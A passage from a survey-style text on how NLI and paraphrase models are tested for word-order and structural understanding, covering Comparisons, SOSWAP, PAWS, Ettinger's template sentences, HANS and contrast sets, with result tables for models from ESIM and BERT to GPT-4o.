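| Only in "same" comparisons | 99.96% | 61.16% |
| Only in more-less comparisons | 67.71% | 99.7% |

The model did much worse on phrases it had seen in only one type of comparison than on phrases it had never seen, possibly because the restricted training created a new cue. A reversed order always means entailment in the more-less items and contradiction in the "same" items. If a phrase appears only in more-less items, a model can learn to associate that phrase and a reversed order with entailment, without relying on the word "less".

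Dasgupta and colleagues compare this with belief bias, the tendency to let beliefs about the world interfere with logic. "Candy is more nutritious than broccoli" entails that broccoli is less nutritious than candy, but people find the inference harder because the premise is false. The effect appears mostly in children and in adults under time pressure, and people can overcome it. The result also limits what the score of over 99% can show, because the program that generated Comparisons spread words evenly across the sentence types. In ordinary text, most words occur far more often in some constructions than in others, and balancing them all would take an enormous amount of extra training data.

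### Swapped subjects and moved adjectives

Nie and colleagues made same-word tests from SNLI premises. For SOSWAP, a program made each hypothesis by swapping the subject and object of a premise. This gave 971 items, most of them contradictions. For ADDAMOD, the program took a premise with two nouns and picked an adjective that SNLI uses with both. It added the adjective to one noun in the premise and to the other in the hypothesis, as in "a young man greets a woman" and "a man greets a young woman". This gave 1,783 items, most of them neutral, as here, where the woman in the premise may or may not be young.

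Nie and colleagues tested seven networks that had learned from SNLI and scored between 85% and 88% on its development data. They also asked people to label 100 items from each set. The table gives the share of each answer for four of the networks, with the intended answer in bold:

| | SOSWAP: entailment | SOSWAP: **contradiction** | ADDAMOD: entailment | ADDAMOD: **neutral** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
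| Decomposable attention | 99.7% | **0.3%** | 99.9% | **0.1%** |
| ESIM | 96.4% | **2.1%** | 85.6% | **4.8%** |
| DR-BiLSTM | 89.7% | **5.5%** | 82.1% | **9.0%** |
| DIIN | 84.9% | **4.5%** | 55.0% | **44.6%** |
| People | 2% | **84%** | 10% | **88%** |

The decomposable attention model compares the words of the two sentences without regard to their order, so it can't distinguish these items from a sentence paired with itself, for which "entailment" is the right label. ESIM and DR-BiLSTM process the words in order but still gave much the same answers as if they didn't. DIIN did better on moved adjectives than the other six networks. Nie and colleagues think this is because it compares short stretches of neighbouring words, and an adjective is usually next to its noun. DIIN did no better than the others on swapped subjects and objects, which may be far apart.

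Human answers also varied, especially on SOSWAP, where 14% were "neutral". A swap doesn't always produce a contradiction, since two people can hug each other. But this variation can't explain the models' errors, because the models overwhelmingly answered "entailment" and people almost never did.

Unlike Comparisons, neither set pairs its items with partners that have another label. A model could get nearly everything right on SOSWAP by always answering "contradiction", or on ADDAMOD by always answering "neutral". The low scores still show that the networks were ignoring differences in structure, but a high score after training on such items would mean little. Nie and colleagues trained ESIM with 20,000 additional items of one type in each pass through the data, and then tested it on both types:

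| Additional training items | Correct on SOSWAP | Correct on ADDAMOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| SOSWAP | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| ADDAMOD | 1.0% | 99.6% |

Training on SOSWAP, which swaps subjects and objects, almost solved that test but barely helped with ADDAMOD, which moves adjectives. The errors suggest that ESIM partly learned to link reordered words with the label it saw in training. After training on SOSWAP, its share of "contradiction" answers on ADDAMOD rose from 9.6% to 26.9%, and after training on ADDAMOD, its share of "neutral" answers on SOSWAP rose from 1.5% to 25.9%. But in each case it still labelled at least two thirds of the unfamiliar pairs "entailment", so it had also learned to recognise the particular change it was trained on.

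Nie and colleagues conclude that success on one type of item shows knowledge of that one rule, not of composition in general. They expect that training on both types would improve both scores, but point out that someone could then invent a third type, such as one that swaps the verbs of a main clause and a subordinate clause. Writing a set for every construction in a language would take too much work. HANS covers more constructions by generating its sentences from templates, but only constructions that its builders chose.

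### PAWS

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applied word swapping to a much wider range of real sentences. Its task is paraphrase identification, which means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but differ in meaning, and the datasets of the time contained few such pairs. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, but only around 1,000 of them have the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on QQP will therefore do well by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

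Zhang and colleagues produced same-word pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences in three steps:

1. A program labels each word with its part of speech and recognises the names of people, places and organisations. The labels form a template, such as "flights from [place] to [place]".
2. The program refills the template from left to right with the sentence's own words and phrases. It uses each one once, and only where the label fits, so the new sentence has exactly the same words.
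3. A language model estimates how natural each new sentence is. The program keeps the best one, $s'$, if its log-likelihood is at most 3 below that of the original sentence $s$, that is, if $LM(s') \ge LM(s) - 3$.

Only about 3% of the candidates were left. Annotators then corrected or rejected the new sentences without seeing the originals. Five annotators judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase. Individual judgements matched the majority 92.0% of the time for Quora and 94.7% for Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four of the five agreed.

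Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so 88% of the Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. To balance the labels, Zhang and colleagues used back-translation, in which they machine-translated sentences into German and then back into English. This tends to preserve the meaning while changing the word order or a few words. Of the 26,897 pairs they made this way, 94.9% were paraphrases.

These pairs don't need to have exactly the same words. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine between the two sentences' lists of word counts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and required at least 0.9:

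$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

One of their examples replaces "formed" with "founded" in "Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians". Each version has ten distinct words, nine of which appear in both, so $\alpha$ is exactly 0.9.

If the dataset only combined the two kinds of pair, identical words would signal "not a paraphrase" and a replaced word would signal "paraphrase". Zhang and colleagues weakened these cues by pairing sentences whose meaning had changed after a swap with back-translations of the same originals, which gave pairs that differ in both wording and meaning. This balances the cues only approximately, so a word-only model could still score above 50% on PAWS.

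PAWS has 108,463 pairs. The Quora part has 12,665, of which 31.3% are paraphrases, and the main Wikipedia part has 65,401, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. The other 30,397 are swapped Wikipedia pairs for additional training. The next table gives the accuracy of five models. They were trained only on QQP for the first two columns, on QQP and about 12,000 Quora pairs from PAWS for the third, and on the Wikipedia part for the last.

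| Model | QQP | PAWS Quora, before | PAWS Quora, after | PAWS Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% | 57.1% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% | 90.4% |

A model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about 31% on the Quora part, and the models trained only on QQP did little better or even worse. Always answering "no" would score about 69%, so ESIM and decomposable attention, which improved to about 67%, may have learned mainly to answer "no" more often. The improvement of DIIN and BERT to about 84% and 85% is much better evidence that they learned to use structure, and BERT improved without losing any accuracy on QQP.

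On the Wikipedia part, the models that make little or no use of word order gained almost nothing from training. Always answering "no" would score about 56% there. When Zhang and colleagues gave the decomposable attention model a layer that reads each sentence in order, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 68.6%.

Training on PAWS carried over between sources better than ESIM's training had carried over between swapped nouns and moved adjectives. Adding the Quora part to DIIN's training data raised its area under the precision-recall curve on the Wikipedia part from 46.0% to 70.5%. Random ranking would score about 44%, and DIIN scored 92.9% when it trained on Wikipedia pairs. But the same program had swapped the words in both parts, so the topic and style changed while the way of combining words did not.

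In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) found that a high score on PAWS did not mean that a model was good at recognising paraphrases in general. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the Wikipedia part of PAWS and tested it on PAWS-X, which has 2,000 of the PAWS test pairs in seven languages. It got only 15.2% of them wrong. But on pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and SICK, whose sentences clearly differed in meaning, it labelled 32.4% and 37.0% respectively as paraphrases.

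Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, showed the opposite pattern. It got between 33% and 45% of PAWS-X wrong, depending on the instructions. Always answering "no" would have got 44% wrong. But it labelled at most 7.3% of the SNLI pairs and 0.9% of the SICK pairs as paraphrases. On PAWS-X alone, XLM-R would look much better at judging meaning than Llama 3 8B.

Michail and colleagues suspected that XLM-R's training data had too many difficult pairs and too few easy ones. Replacing a quarter of the non-paraphrases with random pairs lowered the model's average error across ten datasets only from 27.5% to 26.3%, and replacing three quarters raised it to 36.8%. They could not give a definite explanation.

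They also question some of the labels. One PAWS pair consists of "In 1923, there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and "In 1923, 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902". Llama 3 called this a paraphrase under all three sets of instructions, but the official label is "not a paraphrase". The label is defensible because the second sentence, read literally, makes a type of gun the owner of an inventory. But a reader who knows what a wz. 1902 is may assume the writer meant the same thing both times. Word swapping can easily produce sentences whose most literal reading is the least plausible.

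### Same-word tests on newer models

Scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on Comparisons, SOSWAP or PAWS are hard to find, though running one of these tests would take little effort. Inspect Evals, for example, has a ready-made version of PAWS for testing language models.

*Beyond BLEU* (2026) used the same-word pairs in PAWS-X to compare two ways of scoring translations. BLEU, a standard measure, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. The other method has a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, answer questions about the text. The paper reports how often each method scored a true paraphrase higher than a pair with a changed meaning, where guessing would average 50%. BLEU averaged 61% and the question-based method 83%. The 83% is a result for the whole method, so it doesn't show how accurately Qwen itself would label the pairs.

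In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal vectors for different versions of 94 sentences. Each sentence, such as "the lawyer saved the author", was paired with a passive version that keeps its meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a swapped version that changes it ("the author saved the lawyer"). People's similarity ratings reflected who did what to whom, but the similarity of the sentence vectors in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon mostly reflected whether the two sentences had the same grammatical form. Some of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another, still consistently tracked who did what in both active and passive sentences, so a comparison of whole-sentence vectors can miss information that a model has and could use to answer a question.

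*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tested language models on such questions. Each text gives two facts and ends with a question about one of them. In one example, Ruby eats tuna, Simon eats guava, and the question is "What does Ruby eat?" Another version swaps the two foods, which changes the answer but not the words used, so a model that ignored word order could get at most half of these questions right. Every model answered every question correctly on the eight sets of words reserved for calibration.

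The study also examined how the models' internal vectors changed when the question was about Simon instead of Ruby. The direction of the change stayed the same with different names but reversed when the two facts appeared in the opposite order. So the models seem to find the right fact by whether it came first or second. The order is enough to distinguish the two facts, unlike the role tags in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example.

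## Generating sentences from templates

PAWS and SOSWAP start from sentences that people wrote, so their builders have little control over which words appear in which constructions. A program that generates sentences can put every noun in every role and express the same event in several grammatical forms. Nobody has to label the results, because the program produces each sentence from a given meaning. But the sentences are simple and repetitive, and a model may learn the program's patterns instead of anything general about English.

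### From an event to a sentence

Ettinger and colleagues built such a program in 2018. Suppose a researcher wants sentences about a professor helping a student. The program works in four steps:

1. The researcher describes part of an event. Here the verb is "help", the agent is "professor" and the patient is "student". The researcher can also list words or events that must not appear.
2. The program inserts this partial event into a structural template, which has empty places for verbs and their participants. The simplest templates are single clauses. Others add a relative clause, such as "who is sleeping", to one participant. The event can go into either the main clause or the relative clause.
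3. The program fills the remaining places by going through the verbs and nouns in its vocabulary. It also goes through the possible choices of tense, active or passive voice, and negation.
4. A set of grammar rules turns each completed description into a sentence, using a database of word forms for endings such as the "-ed" in "helped".

A completed description includes the grammatical choices as well as the meaning, so it corresponds to exactly one sentence. The same event can therefore appear in many forms:

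| Form | Sentence | Position of "professor" |
|---|---|---|
| Active | the professor helped the student | before "helped" |
| Passive | the student was helped by the professor | after "helped" |
| Event in a relative clause | the student that the professor helped was sleeping | before "helped" |
| Negated passive with a relative clause | the student who is sleeping was not helped by the professor | after "helped" |

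The professor is the agent of "help" in all four sentences, although no helping took place in the last one. The student is never the agent but comes before "helped" in three of them, so a rule that treats any noun before the verb as the agent would often fail.

The vocabulary contains only nouns for people, and only verbs that can take any of these nouns as subject or object. "The lawyer followed the scientist" is as plausible as the reverse, so a classifier can't rely on general knowledge of who usually does what to whom. Ettinger and colleagues chose fairly common words and allowed at most one relative clause per sentence, to keep the sentences from differing too much from the text that models had trained on. They read large samples to check the grammar. A typical sentence is "the scientist that the professors met is dancing".

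### Probing for roles and negation

Ettinger and colleagues used these sentences to examine sentence vectors. Their method was a probing classifier, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to find out whether they hold a given piece of information. It had two tasks about meaning:

- **Semantic role:** The classifier receives the vector of a sentence, plus a noun and a verb from that sentence, and decides whether the noun is the agent of the verb. For "the professor helped the student", the answer is yes for "professor" and "help" but no for "student" and "help".
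- **Negation:** The sentence contains two verbs and one negation, and the classifier decides whether the negation applies to a given verb. For "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", the answer is yes for "help" and no for "sleep".

Ettinger and colleagues used a classifier with a single hidden layer, trained it on 4,000 items per task and tested it on another 1,000. They kept it simple because a more powerful one might identify the roles from other information in the vector. They also used only 14 nouns and verbs in the questions it was trained and tested on, since it had to learn how each one affects a sentence vector.

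Ettinger and colleagues used several controls to try to rule out easier ways of answering. In the role task, the noun-verb pairs in the test questions never occurred as questions in training, so the classifier couldn't answer by memorizing that professors help people. In the negation task, the program inserted varying numbers of adverbs before both verbs, so the classifier couldn't rely on finding a verb right after "not". Some of the adverbs appeared only in the test. The researchers also replaced the sentence vectors with random ones and, in a separate run, randomized the inputs that identify the noun and verb. Accuracy fell to chance both times, so neither input was enough to answer the questions by itself.

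The last control was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. If it beat chance on a task that requires order, some of the answers would have to be predictable from the words alone, and the researchers could then correct the imbalance in the dataset.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy with vectors from five models. Three other tasks tested whether the vectors held simpler information about which words are present and whether the noun comes before the verb.

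| Model | Semantic role | Negation | Word order | Two words present | One word present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 51.3% | 50.9% | 55.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| InferSent | 50.1% | 97.2% | 86.4% | 70.1% | 100.0% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 63.7% | 99.0% | 92.9% | 79.8% | 100.0% |
| Skip-Thought, forward | 62.3% | 96.6% | 93.2% | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 63.2% | 74.7% | 88.7% | 79.4% | 96.6% |

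The denoising autoencoder learns by reconstructing sentences from damaged copies, and Skip-Thought learns by predicting the sentences before and after the current one. The bag-of-words model scored close to chance on roles and negation, as expected. Its score of 55.0% on word order probably reflects a slight imbalance in the items.

InferSent did no better than the bag-of-words model on semantic roles, although it had trained on SNLI, which many researchers expected to encourage composition. Its vectors did contain information about word order, since the classifier scored 86.4% on that task with the same kind of noun-verb question. Failure to find the two words in the vector therefore can't fully explain the semantic-role result. The result fits the evidence that SNLI rarely requires a model to work out who did what to whom.

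Skip-Thought scored 91.2% on the role task in the small 2016 experiment, which used plain active and passive sentences about one noun. It scored only 62 to 63% on the newer role task, which used relative clauses, several nouns and verbs, and new combinations of them. The newer task is also harder for the classifier, but much of the earlier success may have come from a simple rule about word order.

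Negation was much easier for most of the models. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to connect a negation to the next verb, however many adverbs come between them. This rule seems to work for every kind of sentence their program produces, but it fails for "the professor did not, as the student claimed, help the lawyer", where the next verb is "claimed". The controls removed cues from individual words and adjacent words, but a model could still succeed with this simple structural rule, so a score of 97% doesn't establish that it can find the scope of a negation in general.

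The bidirectional version of Skip-Thought scored only 74.7% on negation. Ettinger and colleagues suggest this may be because each direction has only half as many dimensions, or because a network reading backwards reaches the verb before the negation. InferSent is also bidirectional but scored 97.2%, so reading backwards can't be the whole explanation.

### HANS

A probing classifier shows what information a vector contains, but the model may not use that information when it answers questions. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the answers directly. It can be used with any system that does NLI, including one made of handwritten rules. Its templates target three specific shortcuts, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment" under a certain condition:

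| Shortcut | Condition | Correct for | Wrong for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced" |
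| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" and "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept" |

The three shortcuts are nested, because a complete grammatical unit of the premise is also an unbroken stretch of it, and an unbroken stretch contains only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of items separate by excluding from each group any item that a narrower shortcut would also cover. For example, no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken stretch of its premise.

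Each shortcut has ten templates, five for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. With *N* for a noun, *P* for a preposition and *V* for a verb, one subsequence template is:

$$\text{The } N_1\ P \text{ the } N_2\ V \;\not\rightarrow\; \text{The } N_2\ V$$

A program generated 1,000 items from each template, which makes 30,000 items in total, half of them entailments. If a model gets a share $e$ of the entailments and a share $n$ of the other items right, its overall accuracy is

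$$\text{acc} = \frac{e + n}{2}$$

A model that always follows the shortcuts has $e = 1$ and $n = 0$, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. To distinguish such a model from one that guesses, researchers need to report accuracy on the entailments and the other items separately.

McCoy and colleagues used two controls to make failures easier to interpret. They took most of their vocabulary from Ettinger's program and chose the additional words by hand, to avoid pairs such as "the student read the book" and "the book read the student", where a model could reject the hypothesis simply because it is absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each of the relevant constructions. For example, "the doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "the doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples of "believed" followed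 by a person would have little basis for recognizing this.

HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because contradiction and neutrality are hard to separate in some of its items. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but a reader would probably assume he didn't. McCoy and colleagues counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" answers as non-entailment. Merging the two labels before training instead gave similar results.

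They tested four models trained on MNLI: decomposable attention, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, a network that combines phrases according to a grammatical analysis it receives as input. The columns after MNLI give accuracy on each part of HANS:

| Model | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
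|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. These errors are more informative than a low score alone because McCoy and colleagues had predicted from the shortcuts that the models would wrongly answer "entailment".

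BERT's few successes came mostly from certain templates. It was right on 39% of the items built like the premise "the actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "the actor saw the doctor". It recognized half the cases in which a clause after "if" or "unless" does not follow from the premise. But when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, it was wrong every time.

BERT probably represented subjects and objects even though it failed on swaps. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Goldberg (2019) in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject from the object. They think BERT had the necessary information but didn't learn from MNLI that it matters for inference, because MNLI has few exceptions to the overlap rule. Model design probably mattered too, since SPINN learned from the same data as ESIM and did somewhat better on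 two of the three shortcuts.

Some HANS sentences are also hard for people. McCoy and colleagues tested 200 crowdworkers and excluded everyone who failed any of ten easy check questions. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI in a study by Nangia and Bowman (2019). Three linguists who had not heard of the dataset averaged 97%. Some of the difficult sentences resemble ones known to mislead readers, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", which leads some people to say that Jerry played the violin.

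Unlike the models, the crowdworkers showed no general tendency to answer "entailment". They got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other items right. Their overall score of 76% therefore suggests that the sentences are awkward or demand close attention, and that a model's score should be compared with the linguists' 97% to judge whether the model can apply the rules of English.

### Training on the templates

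To test whether the models failed because MNLI contained too few exceptions, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates and added them to MNLI's training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on nearly every part of HANS, and their accuracy on MNLI rose slightly. SPINN scored at least 90% on every part, but its accuracy on MNLI fell by about three points, and decomposable attention's fell by about six.

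Decomposable attention ignores word order, so its results also show how much of HANS requires word order. After the additional training, it scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap items but 100% on the non-entailed constituent items. The constituent items are easier for such a model because single words indicate their labels. In these templates, "because", "although", "and" and "certainly" signal entailment, while "unless", "or" and "probably" signal non-entailment. A model trained on the templates can therefore solve this part of HANS without using word order. It does need word order for the passives, where entailed and non-entailed hypotheses use the same words in different orders, as in the same-word pairs of Comparisons.

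A perfect score could also mean that BERT had memorized the 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some of them out. In each of five experiments they withheld six templates from training and used those six for testing. The table gives BERT's accuracy on eight of the withheld templates, before and after training on the others:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment? | MNLI only | With other templates |
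|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tourists by the actor called the authors. | The tourists called the authors. | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | No | 25% | 97% |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. | The lawyers advised the manager. | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | No | 8% | 84% |
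| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | No | 50% | 100% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% | 0% |

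The results for "certainly" and "probably" are the best evidence that BERT learned more than the templates it was trained on. The additional training included neither word's template, but BERT distinguished the two well. It had presumably learned the words in pretraining, and learned from other items that such differences affect entailment.

BERT did even better on "unless", scoring 100%, but it had also started to reject nearly all the items with "because". It had apparently replaced one blanket answer with another. Without the entailed partner of each template, this change would have looked like a complete success.

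Passives produced the clearest failure. McCoy and colleagues withheld the two passive templates one at a time, so BERT's training data contained only the other. When all the passives in the additional data were entailments, BERT labeled the withheld non-entailments as entailments, and when all of them were non-entailments, it did the reverse, because it had learned to connect the passive form with a label. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar effect when a noun phrase appeared in only one type of comparison in InferSent's training data.

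McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the training helped BERT with sentences from another source, the "same" items from Comparisons, which differ from HANS in vocabulary and construction. For pairs that are not entailments, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Accuracy on the entailments was 100% throughout. The improvement on short sentences shows that BERT had learned something that applies outside the 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues suspect that accuracy improved less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

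### Control, artificial sentences and memorized patterns

Templates let researchers test a precise prediction thousands of times with little effort. They also help researchers identify which construction causes an error, as with BERT's complete failure on swapped subjects and objects. But 1,000 items from one template differ mainly in their nouns and verbs, so a rule that works for one usually works for the rest. HANS has 30,000 items, but for a question about grammar it is closer to 30 independent tests.

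The sentences are also unusual. Few people would write "the tourists by the actor called the authors", or leave out the comma in "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager". A model could fail on such sentences and still handle most ordinary text well. Success on them doesn't show that a model can handle ordinary text either, since ordinary text contains many constructions that the templates leave out.

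Memorized patterns can affect test results even when a model sees only a few examples in its prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes HANS tests of a 530-billion-parameter model that learned the task from solved examples in its prompt, without additional training. Accuracy rose substantially with more examples when they could come from the same template as the test item. When they always came from other templates, adding more helped much less and often lowered accuracy. The researchers therefore used examples from other templates for their main results.

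Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) later made template writing into a general testing tool called CheckList. A developer might write the pattern "I didn't love the ___", fill the gap with words such as "food" or "flight", and check that a system for classifying opinions labels every result as negative. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) generated semantic fragments, sets of NLI pairs that each cover one area of logic, such as quantifiers, conditionals or comparatives. Models trained on ordinary NLI data did badly on them, but a BERT-based model mastered them after a few minutes of further training, much as BERT had mastered HANS. Here too, the model may have learned the generator's patterns rather than the logic.

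### HANS scores since 2019

BERT still fails on HANS with ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT averaged 52.4% over three training runs. On the non-entailed items, BERT scored 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. The best alternative training method for BERT raised these scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. Results can differ greatly between runs of the same training procedure, as *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had already found.

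General language models improved much more. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight of them on 9,000 HANS items. The table shows four of the models, which received only instructions and no examples. In each pair of numbers, the first is the accuracy on entailments and the second the accuracy on the other items:

| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Average |
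|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% | 90.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% | 73.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% | 67.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% | 57.3% |

GPT-4 made no errors on the non-entailed overlap items, where BERT had failed 84% of the time, but it still accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence items. Llama 2 13B behaved much like the 2019 models on subsequences and constituents. Mistral 7B instead rejected many true entailments, so its high scores on the non-entailed items overstate its ability.

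Prompting the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on non-entailed constituents but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on non-entailed subsequences. A written explanation could also contain the shortcut. Gemini Pro wrongly answered that "the manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "the professor recommended the bankers", and its explanation was that the two sentences had the same syntax.

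Accuracy also depended on whether the prompt included solved examples. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B got between 35% and 54% of the non-entailed items right without examples, but less than 4% after seeing three solved MNLI items. Three items could hardly have taught it the overlap rule, so they probably just made it more inclined to answer "entailment". In tests by Madaan and colleagues, examples instead greatly improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which had done poorly without them.

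The most recent published HANS score for a large general model appears to be for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with no examples in the prompt. They then added an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence to the prompt. Like the event descriptions in Ettinger's program, this formally records who did what to whom, but it leaves out most grammatical detail. With this addition, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87% and its MNLI score fell to 75%.

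Min and colleagues found that the formal records raised GPT-4o's HANS score by exaggerating small differences in wording, rather than by helping it understand the sentences. GPT-4o therefore answered "non-entailment" more often. This helped on HANS, where small differences are often decisive, and hurt on MNLI, where sentences with the same meaning can have quite different wording.

Newer results for small models are lower. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Strengthening the output of several attention heads that help with long-distance grammatical relations raised its score to 54.9%. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a Llama and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MNLI. They got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed items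 right, and a training method based on general descriptions of the task raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o and may well do better on HANS, but a high score could partly reflect training on similar sentences. Madaan and colleagues looked for stretches of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that HANS shared with the pretraining data of their own models and found almost none, so it is unlikely that those models had memorized the sentences. But the templates and the code that fills them are public, and this kind of search could miss training sentences that use the same templates with different words.

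*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on complex generated sentences at six levels of difficulty, each with plausible and implausible versions. HANS avoids absurd sentences so that plausibility can't reveal the answer, whereas this test uses them to measure how much a model relies on plausibility. At the highest level, a Claude model without step-by-step reasoning answered 80.9% of the easy questions correctly for plausible sentences but only 43.0% for implausible ones. Reasoning nearly removed this dependence on plausibility, raising the scores to 94.6% and 91.9%. On the hard questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones.

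## Contrast sets and scoring by groups

Sentences made from templates are often unnatural. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, started from real test items instead. Experts made a few small edits to each chosen item, and most of the edits changed the correct answer. The edited versions keep most of the original's surface cues, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to give every version the same answer and get some of them wrong.

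### Making the edits

Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, each edited by researchers who knew it well, in most cases its original builders. They recommend listing the phenomena the dataset should test, then editing items from the test set to cover the list. They advise against using crowdworkers, who would find it hard to learn what a dataset is supposed to test. Automatic editing is also difficult, because a program that could reliably change an item's correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already.

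The editors also worked without consulting a model's answers. Adversarial filtering, by contrast, uses a model to choose the items, which can tailor a test to that model's weaknesses.

One of the ten datasets, NLVR2, pairs two photos with a sentence that may or may not be true of them. In one item, the sentence describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. The editors made four new versions:

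| Edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | True |
| "Chow dogs" becomes "cats" | False |
| "Two" becomes "three" | False |
| "Similarly-colored" becomes "differently-colored" | False |
| Different photo, same sentence | False |

A model that only checked whether the photos contained dogs would get the "cats" version right but miss the changes in number and colour.

Edits to plain text can be just as small. In MATRES, a dataset that tests the order of events, one sentence describes an officer who "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". The editors changed "once" to "before", which reverses the order. The pairs in Comparisons contain exactly the same words, but these two versions don't, so a bag-of-words model could in principle get both right by learning what "before" usually signals.

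### Scoring a whole set

Gardner and colleagues describe their method in terms of a decision boundary, which normally means the surface that separates inputs with one label from inputs with another. Since sentences don't form a continuous space, they define it as the collection of all inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$. The local decision boundary around a test item $x$ is the part of this collection within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

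$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this local boundary, usually chosen so that $y' \neq y$. The experts judge which edits are small, without a formula for the distance $d$.

A model has contrast consistency on a set if its prediction $\hat{y}$ is correct for every item:

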